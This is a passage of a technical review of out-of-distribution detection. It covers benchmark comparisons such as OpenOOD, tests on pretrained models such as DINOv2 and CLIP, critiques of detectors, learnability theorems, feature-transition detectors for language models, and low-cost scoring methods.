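In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues made a broader comparison, running nearly forty methods under common rules. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD datasets are NINCO, which was cleaned by hand, and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K. The far-OOD datasets are images of plants, images of textures, and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, uses the same OOD data.

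The table gives AUROCs for seven of the methods. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing its score. Rotation prediction trains the network to recognise how far an image has been turned, in addition to its usual task.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
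| MaxLogit | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| GradNorm | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting. Among the nineteen post-hoc detectors with results on all four ID sets, nearest neighbours falls from first on CIFAR-10 to fifteenth on ImageNet-1K in near-OOD detection, while ASH rises from sixteenth to first.

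A rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 if two tests put the detectors in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the near-OOD results of the nineteen detectors, the correlation with ImageNet-1K is 0.28 for CIFAR-10, 0.69 for CIFAR-100 and 0.83 for ImageNet-200. So the order on CIFAR-10 says little about the order on ImageNet-1K, but a test with 200 classes is a fair guide. (A few detectors that do badly almost everywhere raise these figures, and ImageNet-200 has the advantage of sharing its OOD data with ImageNet-1K.)

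Zhang and colleagues blame some of the disagreement on careless testing. They looked at more than 100 recent papers and found that the choice of ID and OOD data varied between them. Some methods had used the OOD test data for training or tuning.

The results also suggest that progress on ImageNet-1K has been mostly on easy cases. ASH beats maximum softmax probability by ten percentage points on far-OOD data but by only two on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that designers of detectors have mainly tested them on far-OOD sets. The best near-OOD result, 0.82, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains on blended and altered copies of each image and wasn't designed for OOD detection.

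Training on a large collection of unrelated images gave the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, an AUROC of 0.95, but Zhang and colleagues could not test this method on ImageNet-1K. With a thousand varied classes as ID data, they found it hard to collect training outliers that did not overlap with the OOD test data. On ImageNet-200, they could use the other 800 classes as outliers. The method did slightly better there than maximum softmax probability on near-OOD data, with an AUROC of 0.85, and slightly worse on far-OOD data.

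Changes in the appearance of known classes reduce AUROC by more than most detectors differ from one another. Adding Zhang and colleagues' altered pictures of known classes to the ID side of ImageNet-1K lowered the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 0.76 to 0.61. MOS had the smallest drop, from 0.73 to 0.66, perhaps because a drawing of a dog still looks more like an animal than anything else. The classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary images, so some of the additional OOD flags would have been useful warnings.

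### Larger pretrained models and harder tests

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make detection easier. Zhang and colleagues tried two vision transformers that were about five percentage points more accurate than the ResNet-50 and found no clear improvement in detection. ASH did much worse on them than on the ResNet-50. Better pretraining did help. In every detection test, a linear classifier trained on the frozen representations of DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels on a large image collection, outperformed a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet. CLIP, used without training on ImageNet, was clearly better only on far-OOD data.

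Strong pretrained models have made some older tests unreliable or too easy. Several teams had reported that vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K were excellent detectors in tests with CIFAR. In the ICML 2022 version of their study, Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that ImageNet-21K and CIFAR share some subjects, so they built a new OOD set, Species, from hundreds of species that do not occur in ImageNet-21K. The transformers were not especially effective on this set, though MaxLogit still improved on maximum softmax probability.

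Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, built OODDB because large pretrained models were getting near-perfect results on existing tests. It splits the classes of a single data set in half, so the ID and OOD images come from the same source. In one test, 98 car models are ID and 98 others are OOD. Other tests use aerial photographs, textures, scenes and everyday objects. In some, the reference and test images also differ in style, so a detector may have to compare drawings with photographs. Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that large pretrained models greatly improve detection without fine-tuning, although fine-tuning is still better in some situations. None of these tests has more than 198 ID classes, so their difficulty comes from changes of style and from how closely the OOD images resemble the ID ones.

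Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did vary the number of classes with a strong pretrained model. They fine-tuned DINOv2 on 100 ImageNet classes or on all 1,000, and drew OOD images from the same four sources as Huang and Li. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, these were the shares of OOD images accepted:

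| Detector on DINOv2 | 100 ID classes | 1,000 ID classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 21% | 48% |
| MaxLogit | 24% | 46% |
| Nearest neighbours | 13% | 28% |
| Mixture of feature experts | 8% | 17% |

In this comparison with 1,000 classes, MaxLogit did not clearly improve on maximum softmax probability. It accepted slightly fewer OOD images but had a lower AUROC (0.85 against 0.87). MOS accepted 26% of OOD images, only two percentage points fewer than nearest neighbours.

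Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 with nearest neighbours accepted 29% of OOD images. Fine-tuning on 1,000 classes lowered this by only one percentage point, while raising classification accuracy from 82% to 86%. Detection got worse on three of the four OOD sets, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model was losing its ability to generalise. But each loss was below three percentage points, and a seven-point gain on textures outweighed them.

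The mixture of feature experts groups classes as MOS does, but divides the model as well as its outputs. Zhao and colleagues sort the classes into groups by meaning and then adjust the groups by visual similarity. They replace the last block of the network with one copy, called an expert, for each group. A small router sends each image to one expert, which learns to distinguish the classes in its group and to recognise images from outside that group. They also train on blends of two images, and blend less heavily for classes the model already recognises well.

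The method reduced the error by about 40% with both 100 and 1,000 classes, so the error still doubled from the smaller number to the larger. It requires labelled data and 40 passes through the training set, which Zhao and colleagues ran on eight graphics cards. Processing an image should take about as much computation as before, because each image goes through only one expert, but all the experts have to stay in memory.

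### Class count, realistic images or harder OOD data

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so the two datasets can be used to study class count without changing image size. Zhang and colleagues used the same network design and far-OOD sets for both. With 100 classes instead of 10, far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.78 for maximum softmax probability and from 0.93 to 0.82 for nearest neighbours. More realistic images cannot explain the drop, but part of it may be because CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class.

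There is little evidence that realistic images make detection harder by themselves. Maximum softmax probability did better on ImageNet-200 than on CIFAR-100, even though ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes and much larger photographs. Its AUROCs on ImageNet-200 were 0.83 for near-OOD data and 0.90 for far-OOD data. The comparison is only rough, because the two benchmarks use different OOD sets.

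Harder OOD data do worsen detection, even when the model and ID classes stay the same. Zhao and colleagues tested DINOv2 with 1,000 random classes from the photograph collection OpenImages as ID data and other classes from the same collection as OOD data. The nearest-neighbour method accepted 8% of OOD images as ID when the OOD classes were chosen at random, and 17% when they were closely related to the ID classes. For maximum softmax probability, the share rose from 31% to 54%.

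The difficulty of an OOD set also depends on the model. On ImageNet-O and NINCO, which are considered difficult, DINOv2 accepted 9% of the images as in-distribution, compared with 29% on the four usual sets. A model trained on image-text pairs showed the opposite pattern, accepting 77% on the difficult sets and 54% on the usual ones.

Detection therefore seems to get worse on large image sets because there are more classes and the OOD images resemble them, with no clear contribution from realism. Dilution explains only part of the effect of class count, because nearest neighbours doesn't use the softmax and still gets worse. A likely reason is that more classes fill more of the representation space, so an OOD image is more likely to lie close to one of them. These experiments don't separate the number of classes from their similarity. Compared with ImageNet-1K, detection might worsen much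 less with 1,000 unrelated classes and more with 100 nearly identical ones.

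## What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on web-scale data?

In the DINOv2 tests, an image counted as out-of-distribution if its class was not among the in-distribution classes, although DINOv2's pretraining data probably included many similar images. This mismatch hardly arises with a small classifier, because its training images and the classes it should recognise come from the same data set. Developers pretrain a large model on a vast mixture of web data, often fine-tune it on a smaller data set for a particular task, and then deploy it in a service with its own purpose. An input can be unfamiliar at one of these stages and normal at the others.

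### Pretraining data, task data and intended use

"Out-of-distribution" can mean outside the pretraining data, outside the fine-tuning or task data, or outside the deployer's intended use. Suppose a hospital takes a language model pretrained on web text, fine-tunes it on 20,000 conversations between doctors and patients of all ages, and deploys it to answer adults' questions about their own prescriptions. If a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a four-year-old, the question is outside the intended use, although the pretraining and fine-tuning data probably both contain similar questions.

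| OOD means outside... | Reference for the detector | Is the question OOD? |
|---|---|---|
| the pretraining data | web text | No, because many websites discuss children's doses |
| the fine-tuning data | the 20,000 conversations | No, because many of them concern children |
| the intended use | the hospital's approved purpose | Yes, because the service is for adults' own prescriptions |

If the hospital had fine-tuned the model only on conversations with adults, the parent's question would also be outside the fine-tuning data. By contrast, an adult's question about a drug that went on sale last month is outside the pretraining data, but the hospital wants the service to handle it. The chatbot may need to look up the new drug, whereas it should refer the parent elsewhere even if it knows the correct dose.

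The pretraining definition is the hardest to apply. Deployers often can't inspect the data, as Djurisic and colleagues observed. Even with full access, they would find few subjects absent from it, so hardly any source would meet the strict definition from Zhang and colleagues. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that training on broad web data has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

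### Test images that the model may have seen

Published tests of CLIP-like models define in-distribution (ID) by a list of class names rather than by the pretraining data. These models compare an image with written class names, so the researcher chooses the ID classes by listing them, and images of other things count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, warns of "OOD information leakage", because the model may have learned about the supposedly unknown classes during pretraining. It recommends test images from specialised fields, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs.

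Copies of test images seem to be rare in training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a search of CLIP's training data for duplicates of images from 35 test sets. Nine sets had no detectable overlap, and the average overlap was 3.2%. The highest was 21.5%, for a set built from a photograph collection that had also supplied some of the training data.

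These were classification tests, but the percentages give an idea of how much copies could inflate an OOD score. AUROC is an average over the OOD images. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and 3.2% of the OOD images are copies, then even if it ranks every copy perfectly, its AUROC on the rest is at least

$$\frac{0.90-0.032}{1-0.032}\approx 0.897$$

With 21.5% copies, the lower limit is 0.873.

Training images that resemble test images are a bigger concern than copies of them. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the original CLIP analysis for assuming that the overlapping images follow the same distribution as the rest of the test set. Its own comparison covers only a small subset of the training data, but suggests that CLIP did well on naturally varied photographs partly because it had trained on similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization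 Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that a model trained on LAION data tends to be more accurate on test images that resemble those in LAION-400M, a large web collection of captioned images. The correlation is strong, but could partly be because common subjects are easier to classify.

Retraining gives more direct evidence. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared CLIP models trained only on natural images with CLIP models trained on equally large random samples of web images. On test sets cleaned of misplaced images, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on natural images, but on most sets of renditions, such as drawings, the models trained only on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate as the others. The ratio was similar at every training-set size tested.

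That experiment measured classification, so it doesn't show how far a detector's AUROC would fall without the exposure. It does suggest that published scores for CLIP-like models are poor evidence of how well they detect subjects missing from pretraining. The scores are still informative about how well a model can keep familiar but unwanted subjects out of a service. For example, if an operator wants a car-recognition service to reject pictures of plants, it doesn't matter that CLIP has seen plants.

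Familiarity with OOD classes may even help detection, because a model that has learned about plants can tell them apart from cars. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares 25 pretrained models on four benchmarks and finds that large CLIP models detect OOD images well without labels. But exposure does not make the tests trivial. *In or Out?* tests two CLIP models without fine-tuning them on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the models also accepted 52% to 71% of the images in OOD sets cleaned of ID objects, depending on the model and score.

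### Do features and logits measure membership?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the detectors themselves. A classifier of cats and dogs has to learn only what separates cats from dogs, which may not include anything that separates both from airplanes. Distance in its representation space shows whether an input produces unusual features. Its logits show how unsure it is about which known label applies. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another distribution, which is

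$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of ID and OOD data. ID data alone provide information only about $p_{\text{in}}$.

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that even a perfect model of the ID data may not give the best detector. ID values follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD values follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that knows the ID curve exactly flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that wrongly places the ID centre at an extremely large negative number treats higher values as more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is 0.92. The wrong model does better because the OOD data happen to lie above the ID data, and it would do far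 worse if they were centred at −2.

Their experiments with classifiers show the same problem. They trained a small network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network classified 95% of in-distribution images correctly, but its representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54.

Scores based on logits do poorly on ImageNet photographs with several correct labels, for much the same reason they do poorly on similar dog breeds. When Li and colleagues used these scores to separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set designed to test for new subjects, AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 models and several OOD sets, logit scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

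To test how well the representations separate ID from OOD data, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both. They define irreducible error as 1 minus this oracle's AUROC. The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, partly because it uses dimensions that don't help separate the two kinds of data. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the OOD data, and the choice that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made textures and plants harder to detect.

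Larger models reduced these errors, but the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model. The best practical detector still performed much worse than the oracle.

The argument also applies to ensembles and the Laplace approximation. More ID data narrows the range of parameters that fit, so the predictions of plausible networks differ less, even on OOD inputs. Li and colleagues tested this with a Laplace approximation on the last layer and found that detection got worse as the training set grew. Training on OOD examples helps only if they resemble the inputs that arrive later. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "unknown" class. It labelled bottles and cans as unknown but often failed to label hamsters and mice that way.

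The critique's best evidence concerns classifiers trained on a few classes, whose training rewards little beyond telling those classes apart. Broad pretraining addresses part of this problem, and Li and colleagues agree that it generally improves detection. The oracle's error may also be reducible, because a nonlinear classifier might separate representations that a linear one can't, and earlier layers may contain information that the last representation has lost. Even if 0.95 were the highest score DINOv2 could reach, there would be much room for improvement, since the best near-OOD result for ImageNet-1K in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark was 0.82.

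One way to handle unhelpful dimensions is to adjust the covariance for each input, as Guo and colleagues do. This is at best a partial solution, because their detector still accepted about half of the OOD images on a ResNet-50.

Some of the errors Li and colleagues count may also be acceptable in practice. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then used SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, as OOD data. Detectors based on uncertainty scores accepted over 95% of the SNLI pairs. But SNLI poses the same task with the same labels, so a deployer might want the model to answer these pairs. The critique explains why detectors can fail without warning when the OOD data change, but it doesn't show that indirect measures are useless. ASH's far-OOD AUROC of 0.96 on ImageNet-1K suggests they can be useful.

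### What the learnability theorems rule out

The missing information about $p_{\text{out}}$ also limits what any algorithm can learn. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that the available detectors can achieve. The algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration and for any share of OOD inputs. They prove that no algorithm can do so if all pairs of distributions are possible, unless the set of available detectors is trivial.

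When ID and OOD data overlap, the training data may not determine which inputs a detector should flag. Suppose that the only possible inputs are A and B. All ID inputs are A, while the OOD inputs are half A and half B. A detector should always flag B, but whether it should flag A depends on $\pi$, the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If it accepts A, it misses half of the OOD inputs, for an overall error rate of $\pi/2$. If it flags A, it rejects every ID input, for an error rate of $1-\pi$. Accepting A is therefore better only when $\pi$ is below two thirds. The training data consist entirely of A whatever the value of $\pi$, so the algorithm can't use them to decide whether to flag A.

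Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable under these conditions:

- For every input, at least one available detector would flag it.
- The set of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is normally finite for neural networks of a fixed size.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

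Detection is difficult because a finite sample leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap could be ID under one pair of distributions and OOD under another. For standard neural networks, they show that detection when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital inputs meet the first condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so we can infer little from a guarantee that relies on finiteness about detection with realistic amounts of data.

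The theorem doesn't rule out detectors that work for particular kinds of OOD data. Fang and colleagues prove that far-OOD detection can be learnable if a minimum distance separates the ID and OOD data, and that nearest-neighbour detection then succeeds under mild further conditions. They also prove that when the number of ID distributions is limited, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector can be nearly optimal against all the OOD distributions that might accompany it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), an extended version of the paper, adapts the theory to the usual evaluation measures and again notes that some of the conditions for impossibility may not hold in practice.

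Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the required number of examples depend on the distribution. Even then, detection is not always learnable when ID and OOD data don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. But it is learnable if a known minimum distance $\tau$ separates the two kinds of data. Anything within $\tau$ of a training example must then be ID, so a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold $\tau$ never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Detection on such non-overlapping data is also learnable if either kind has a sufficiently smooth density.

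These results concern how much can be learned from in-distribution (ID) data with unlimited memory and running time, so they are not evidence that detection gets harder as models grow. With finitely many inputs, once a network is large enough for the guarantee to hold, the guarantee also holds for suitably larger networks.

### Restricting a language model to a domain

Under the intended-use definition, a deployer needs neither the pretraining data nor a complete description of OOD inputs, but does need examples of normal use. Shaheen and Mendelson's method takes this approach for language models. (Trust The Typical, which also screens prompts, defines normal use by a set of safe prompts.) It has four steps:

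1. **Collect activations.** The model processes the text, and the detector reads the activations after every layer.
2. **Translate them into features.** A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts, such as company earnings. The method uses a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features for each layer.
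3. **Keep the main features.** The detector averages each feature over the text, removes features that occur in almost any text, and keeps the ten strongest in each layer.
4. **Score the transitions.** From in-scope texts, the detector has already counted how often feature $i$ in one layer occurs together with feature $j$ in the next. It turns these counts into probabilities:

$$p_\ell(j\mid i)=\frac{C_\ell(i,j)+a}{N_\ell(i)+aD}$$

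$C_\ell(i,j)$ is the count for the pair, $N_\ell(i)$ is the total for all pairs that start with $i$, $D$ is the number of features, and $a$ is a small constant that prevents probabilities of zero. The detector score is the average of $-\log p_\ell(j\mid i)$ over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. If $N_\ell(i)=1{,}000$, $D=16{,}000$ and $a=0.01$, for example, a pair that occurred 80 times adds 2.7 to the sum before averaging, and a pair that never occurred adds 11.7. Texts with many unusual transitions therefore get high scores.

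The method needs no OOD examples or fine-tuning, but it does need access to the activations and a trained autoencoder for every layer. Shaheen and Mendelson call it lightweight, which is true of counting transitions but less so of running the autoencoders. On Gemma2-2B, the smaller of the two models tested, encoding every layer takes about a billion multiplications per token, compared with two to three billion for the model itself.

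Shaheen and Mendelson compared the method with the likelihood ratio between a base model and a fine-tuned one. These are some of the AUROCs, with the AG News figures averaged over four choices of the ID topic:

| ID data | OOD data | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newsgroup posts | film reviews (IMDB) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
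| one AG News topic | the other three topics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| five kinds of assistant request (SNIPS) | two other kinds | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | requests of no listed kind | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The likelihood ratio detected OOD texts almost perfectly when they came from a different source, and the transition method was clearly better only on AG News. The larger model helped on CLINC150 but made the transition scores worse on AG News and SNIPS.

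The transitions and the autoencoder both seem to improve detection. In a simpler version of the score, checking pairs of features from neighbouring layers gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for checking each layer's features separately. With another scoring model on AG News, replacing the autoencoder's features with raw activations lowered AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75.

Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result on CLINC150 to features that are too coarse to distinguish 150 specific kinds of request. The breadth of the ID data may also matter, since accepting so many kinds of request makes many transitions normal. On AG News, some errors come from the labels. With business news as ID data, the detector accepted an article about Intel's profits that was labeled technology, but that a reader might also have called business news.

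This kind of detector learns what permitted texts have in common, which may not match the deployer's intended rule. The hospital's chatbot should answer an adult who asks about their own ibuprofen dose but not a parent who asks about a child's. Both questions would probably activate features for medicines and doses, so the detector could give them similar scores. To enforce the rule, the hospital would probably need a classifier trained on examples of both kinds of question, or an explicit check of the patient's age.

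## Which detectors need only one ordinary forward pass, and how well do they work?

Many detectors add almost no computation because they use values that the ordinary forward pass already produces, such as the logits, the activations just before them, or the representations from one or more layers. Shaheen and Mendelson's method, by contrast, has to run an autoencoder on every layer. Most measurements of how well detectors work come from image models, and a method that works well on one type of network can fail completely on another.

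### Energy and its refinements

Maximum softmax probability depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the score ignores whether the logits are high or low overall. The energy score takes this into account:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)}$$

The detector flags inputs with high energy. The dog photograph from the earlier example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, has an energy of −4.2. The teapot, with logits of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, has an energy of −2.4.

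The largest logit usually dominates the sum, so energy tends to behave like MaxLogit. The two scores differ when many classes have similar logits. In the earlier example, the dog that fits ten breeds equally well has an energy of −12.3 and the OOD image has −8.3. That is a gap of 4, while their largest logits, 10 and 8, differ by only 2. But many moderate logits can also add up to make an image look familiar. An image with a logit of 3 for all 1,000 classes has an energy of −9.9, so it would look more familiar than that OOD image.

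Several later methods change the activations or the logits before computing the energy. They rely on the finding that OOD images often produce a few abnormally large activations. Let $h$ be the activations that enter the last layer. Three of the methods use the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{top}} h_i}$$

where "top" means a chosen share of the largest activations, such as 5%. The ratio is close to 1 when a few large activations make up most of the total, and it tends to be higher for ID images. The methods work as follows:

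- ReAct caps every activation at a limit that it takes from training data, so a few extreme values can't inflate the logits.
- ASH sets most of the smaller activations to zero. Its best-known version, ASH-S, then multiplies the remaining ones by $e^{r}$.
- SCALE keeps all the activations and multiplies them by $e^{r}$.
- Logit scaling, from Djurisic and colleagues, leaves the activations alone and multiplies the logits by $r^2$.

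Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both have logits of 4, 2 and 1, and activations that add up to 100. The top 5% of activations add up to 20 in the ID image, so $r$ is 5, and to 40 in the OOD image, so $r$ is 2.5. The plain energy is −4.2 for both. Logit scaling multiplies the logits by 25 and 6.25, which gives energies of −100 and −25. SCALE's factors, 148 and 12, are further apart.

These changes greatly improve detection on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Djurisic and colleagues compare the methods on OOD images of plants, scenes and textures, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. On average, maximum softmax probability accepted 67% of the OOD images, energy 58%, ReAct 31%, ASH-S 23%, and SCALE and logit scaling 20% each. A version of ASH that removes small activations but doesn't scale the rest accepted 50%, so most of the gain seems to come from the scaling.

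The gain is smaller on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data. On the OpenOOD benchmark's near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, SCALE and logit scaling each have an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for both maximum softmax probability and energy. On the far-OOD sets, they reach about 0.965, compared with 0.85 for maximum softmax probability and 0.89 for energy.

The extra computation is tiny. For a ResNet-50, computing $r$ means adding up 2,048 numbers and finding the largest 102 of them, while the network performs about 4 billion multiplications. Only ReAct needs training data. Djurisic and colleagues note that ReAct, ASH and SCALE can slightly lower classification accuracy because they alter the activations. An operator could avoid this by classifying with the original logits and running the last layer again on the altered activations for detection, which takes about 2 million multiplications.

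Logit scaling still requires choosing what share of activations counts as "top". Djurisic and colleagues recommend 5% after trying different values on the same four ImageNet OOD sets, so their results may be slightly optimistic.

### The gains mostly disappear on transformers

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformers behind most current large models. Djurisic and colleagues also compare the methods on eight ImageNet classifiers. Two are convolutional, four are transformers (two ViTs and two Swins), and two are MLP-Mixers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the same four OOD sets. OptFS is another method that reshapes activations, using statistics from training data.

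| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ReAct | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| ASH-S | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| SCALE | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Logit scaling | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
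| OptFS | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

On ResNet-50, logit scaling beats maximum softmax probability by 13 percentage points. Its average lead over the eight models is only two points, and it does worse on ViT-L/16 and Swin-B. On the transformers, ASH-S ranks ID images as more anomalous than OOD images about five times out of six. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of about 0.84, but an operator would have to know in advance that the ranking was backwards. Energy alone also does worse than maximum softmax probability on all three transformers in the table, so the later changes aren't the only cause of the failures.

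One likely cause is negative activations. The activations that enter the last layer of a ResNet-50 are never negative, but those of ViT, Swin and MLP-Mixer can be. Positive and negative values can then nearly cancel in the numerator of $r$, so the ratio no longer measures how concentrated the activations are. Djurisic and colleagues improved detection on these networks by setting negative activations to zero before applying logit scaling. Negative activations can't be the whole explanation, because logit scaling still did badly on ViT-L/16. Djurisic and colleagues suggest that the features of these networks are also more complex and less structured.

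Most of the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, so the comparison doesn't show how ASH or SCALE would perform with the same correction for negative values. Even so, its results mean a deployer can't assume a method tested on ResNet-50 will work on a transformer without changes.

It is also unclear how to apply these scores to a language model. Its logits score possible next tokens, so a low energy would mean that the model strongly favours some tokens, but not necessarily that the prompt is of a familiar kind.

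### Stopping early and reading the middle layers

A detector can sometimes use less than a full forward pass. Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021), in *MOOD*, trained an image network with a classifier after each of its five blocks, so that processing can stop at any of these exits. They choose the exit before running the network, from the size of the image after lossless compression:

$$I(x) = \min\left(\left\lceil k\,\frac{L(x)}{L_{\max}} \right\rceil,\; k\right)$$

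Here $k$ is the number of exits, $L(x)$ is the compressed size of the image, and $L_{\max}$ is the largest compressed size among ID images. With five exits, an image whose compressed size is 30% of the maximum leaves at the second exit, where the detector computes its energy. Typical energies differ between exits, so the detector subtracts the average energy of ID images at that exit, which lets it use one threshold for all five.

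Early exits reduced the number of operations by 22% on average across ten OOD sets, and by 71% on a set of very simple images. Detection was slightly better than with the energy score at the last exit, with AUROC rising from 0.905 to 0.913 when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and from 0.845 to 0.850 when it was CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy barely changed.

However, choosing an exit for each image may not be necessary. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, always stopping at the fourth exit gave an AUROC of 0.853 and used 16% fewer operations than the full network. The 22% saving is also an average over OOD images, while most of a service's traffic is normally in-distribution. If the in-distribution images are detailed, most of them will go through the whole network.

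Lin and colleagues tested a network with only 2.8 million parameters on 32-by-32-pixel images. Applying the method to an existing large model would require training classifiers for the earlier exits. They measured savings in operations, but waiting time may not fall by the same proportion on a GPU that processes images in batches.

Other detectors run the whole network and combine information from several layers. The 2018 Mahalanobis method did this but needed OOD examples to weight the layers. The method in *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) needs only unlabelled ID images. It computes a common CLIP score at several layers and averages the results. The score is the highest probability obtained after converting how well an image matches each class name into probabilities.

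The method chooses layers by comparing combinations of up to five that always include the last layer. For each combination, it makes a histogram of the ID images' scores and calculates the entropy, which is low when the scores are concentrated in a few bars. It keeps the combination with the lowest entropy. The selection takes about 50 seconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and only has to happen once.

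The benefit depends heavily on the model. With ImageNet-1K as ID data and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 42% to 31% for CLIP ViT-B/16, but only from 37.2% to 37.1% for the larger CLIP ViT-L/14. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the larger model's layers repeating more of the same information. They also found little benefit for vision transformers trained on labelled images. Even for CLIP ViT-B/16, the results varied by type of OOD image. The share of textures accepted fell from 57% to 26%, but the share of scene images from SUN rose from 37% to 46%.

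On near-OOD data, using the middle layers raised average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76. Maximum softmax probability with an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about the same on the same OOD sets, although CLIP is at a disadvantage because it was not trained on ImageNet labels. Choosing layers at random worked about as well on average as choosing them by entropy, but the results of random selection varied widely. Most of the improvement may therefore come from averaging, with entropy selection mainly helping to avoid bad combinations.

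The added memory and latency seem small. On ViT-B/16, peak memory rose from 0.57 GB to 0.63 GB and average latency from 218 to 225 milliseconds. For a CLIP model with a ResNet design, latency rose from 68 to 74 milliseconds. But the reported variation in latency was at least 60 milliseconds in every case, far larger than these differences. ViT-B/32 took 211 milliseconds even though it divides an image into a quarter as many patches as ViT-B/16, which suggests that much of the measured time was fixed software overhead. The timings therefore suggest that the added latency is low, but they don't measure it precisely.

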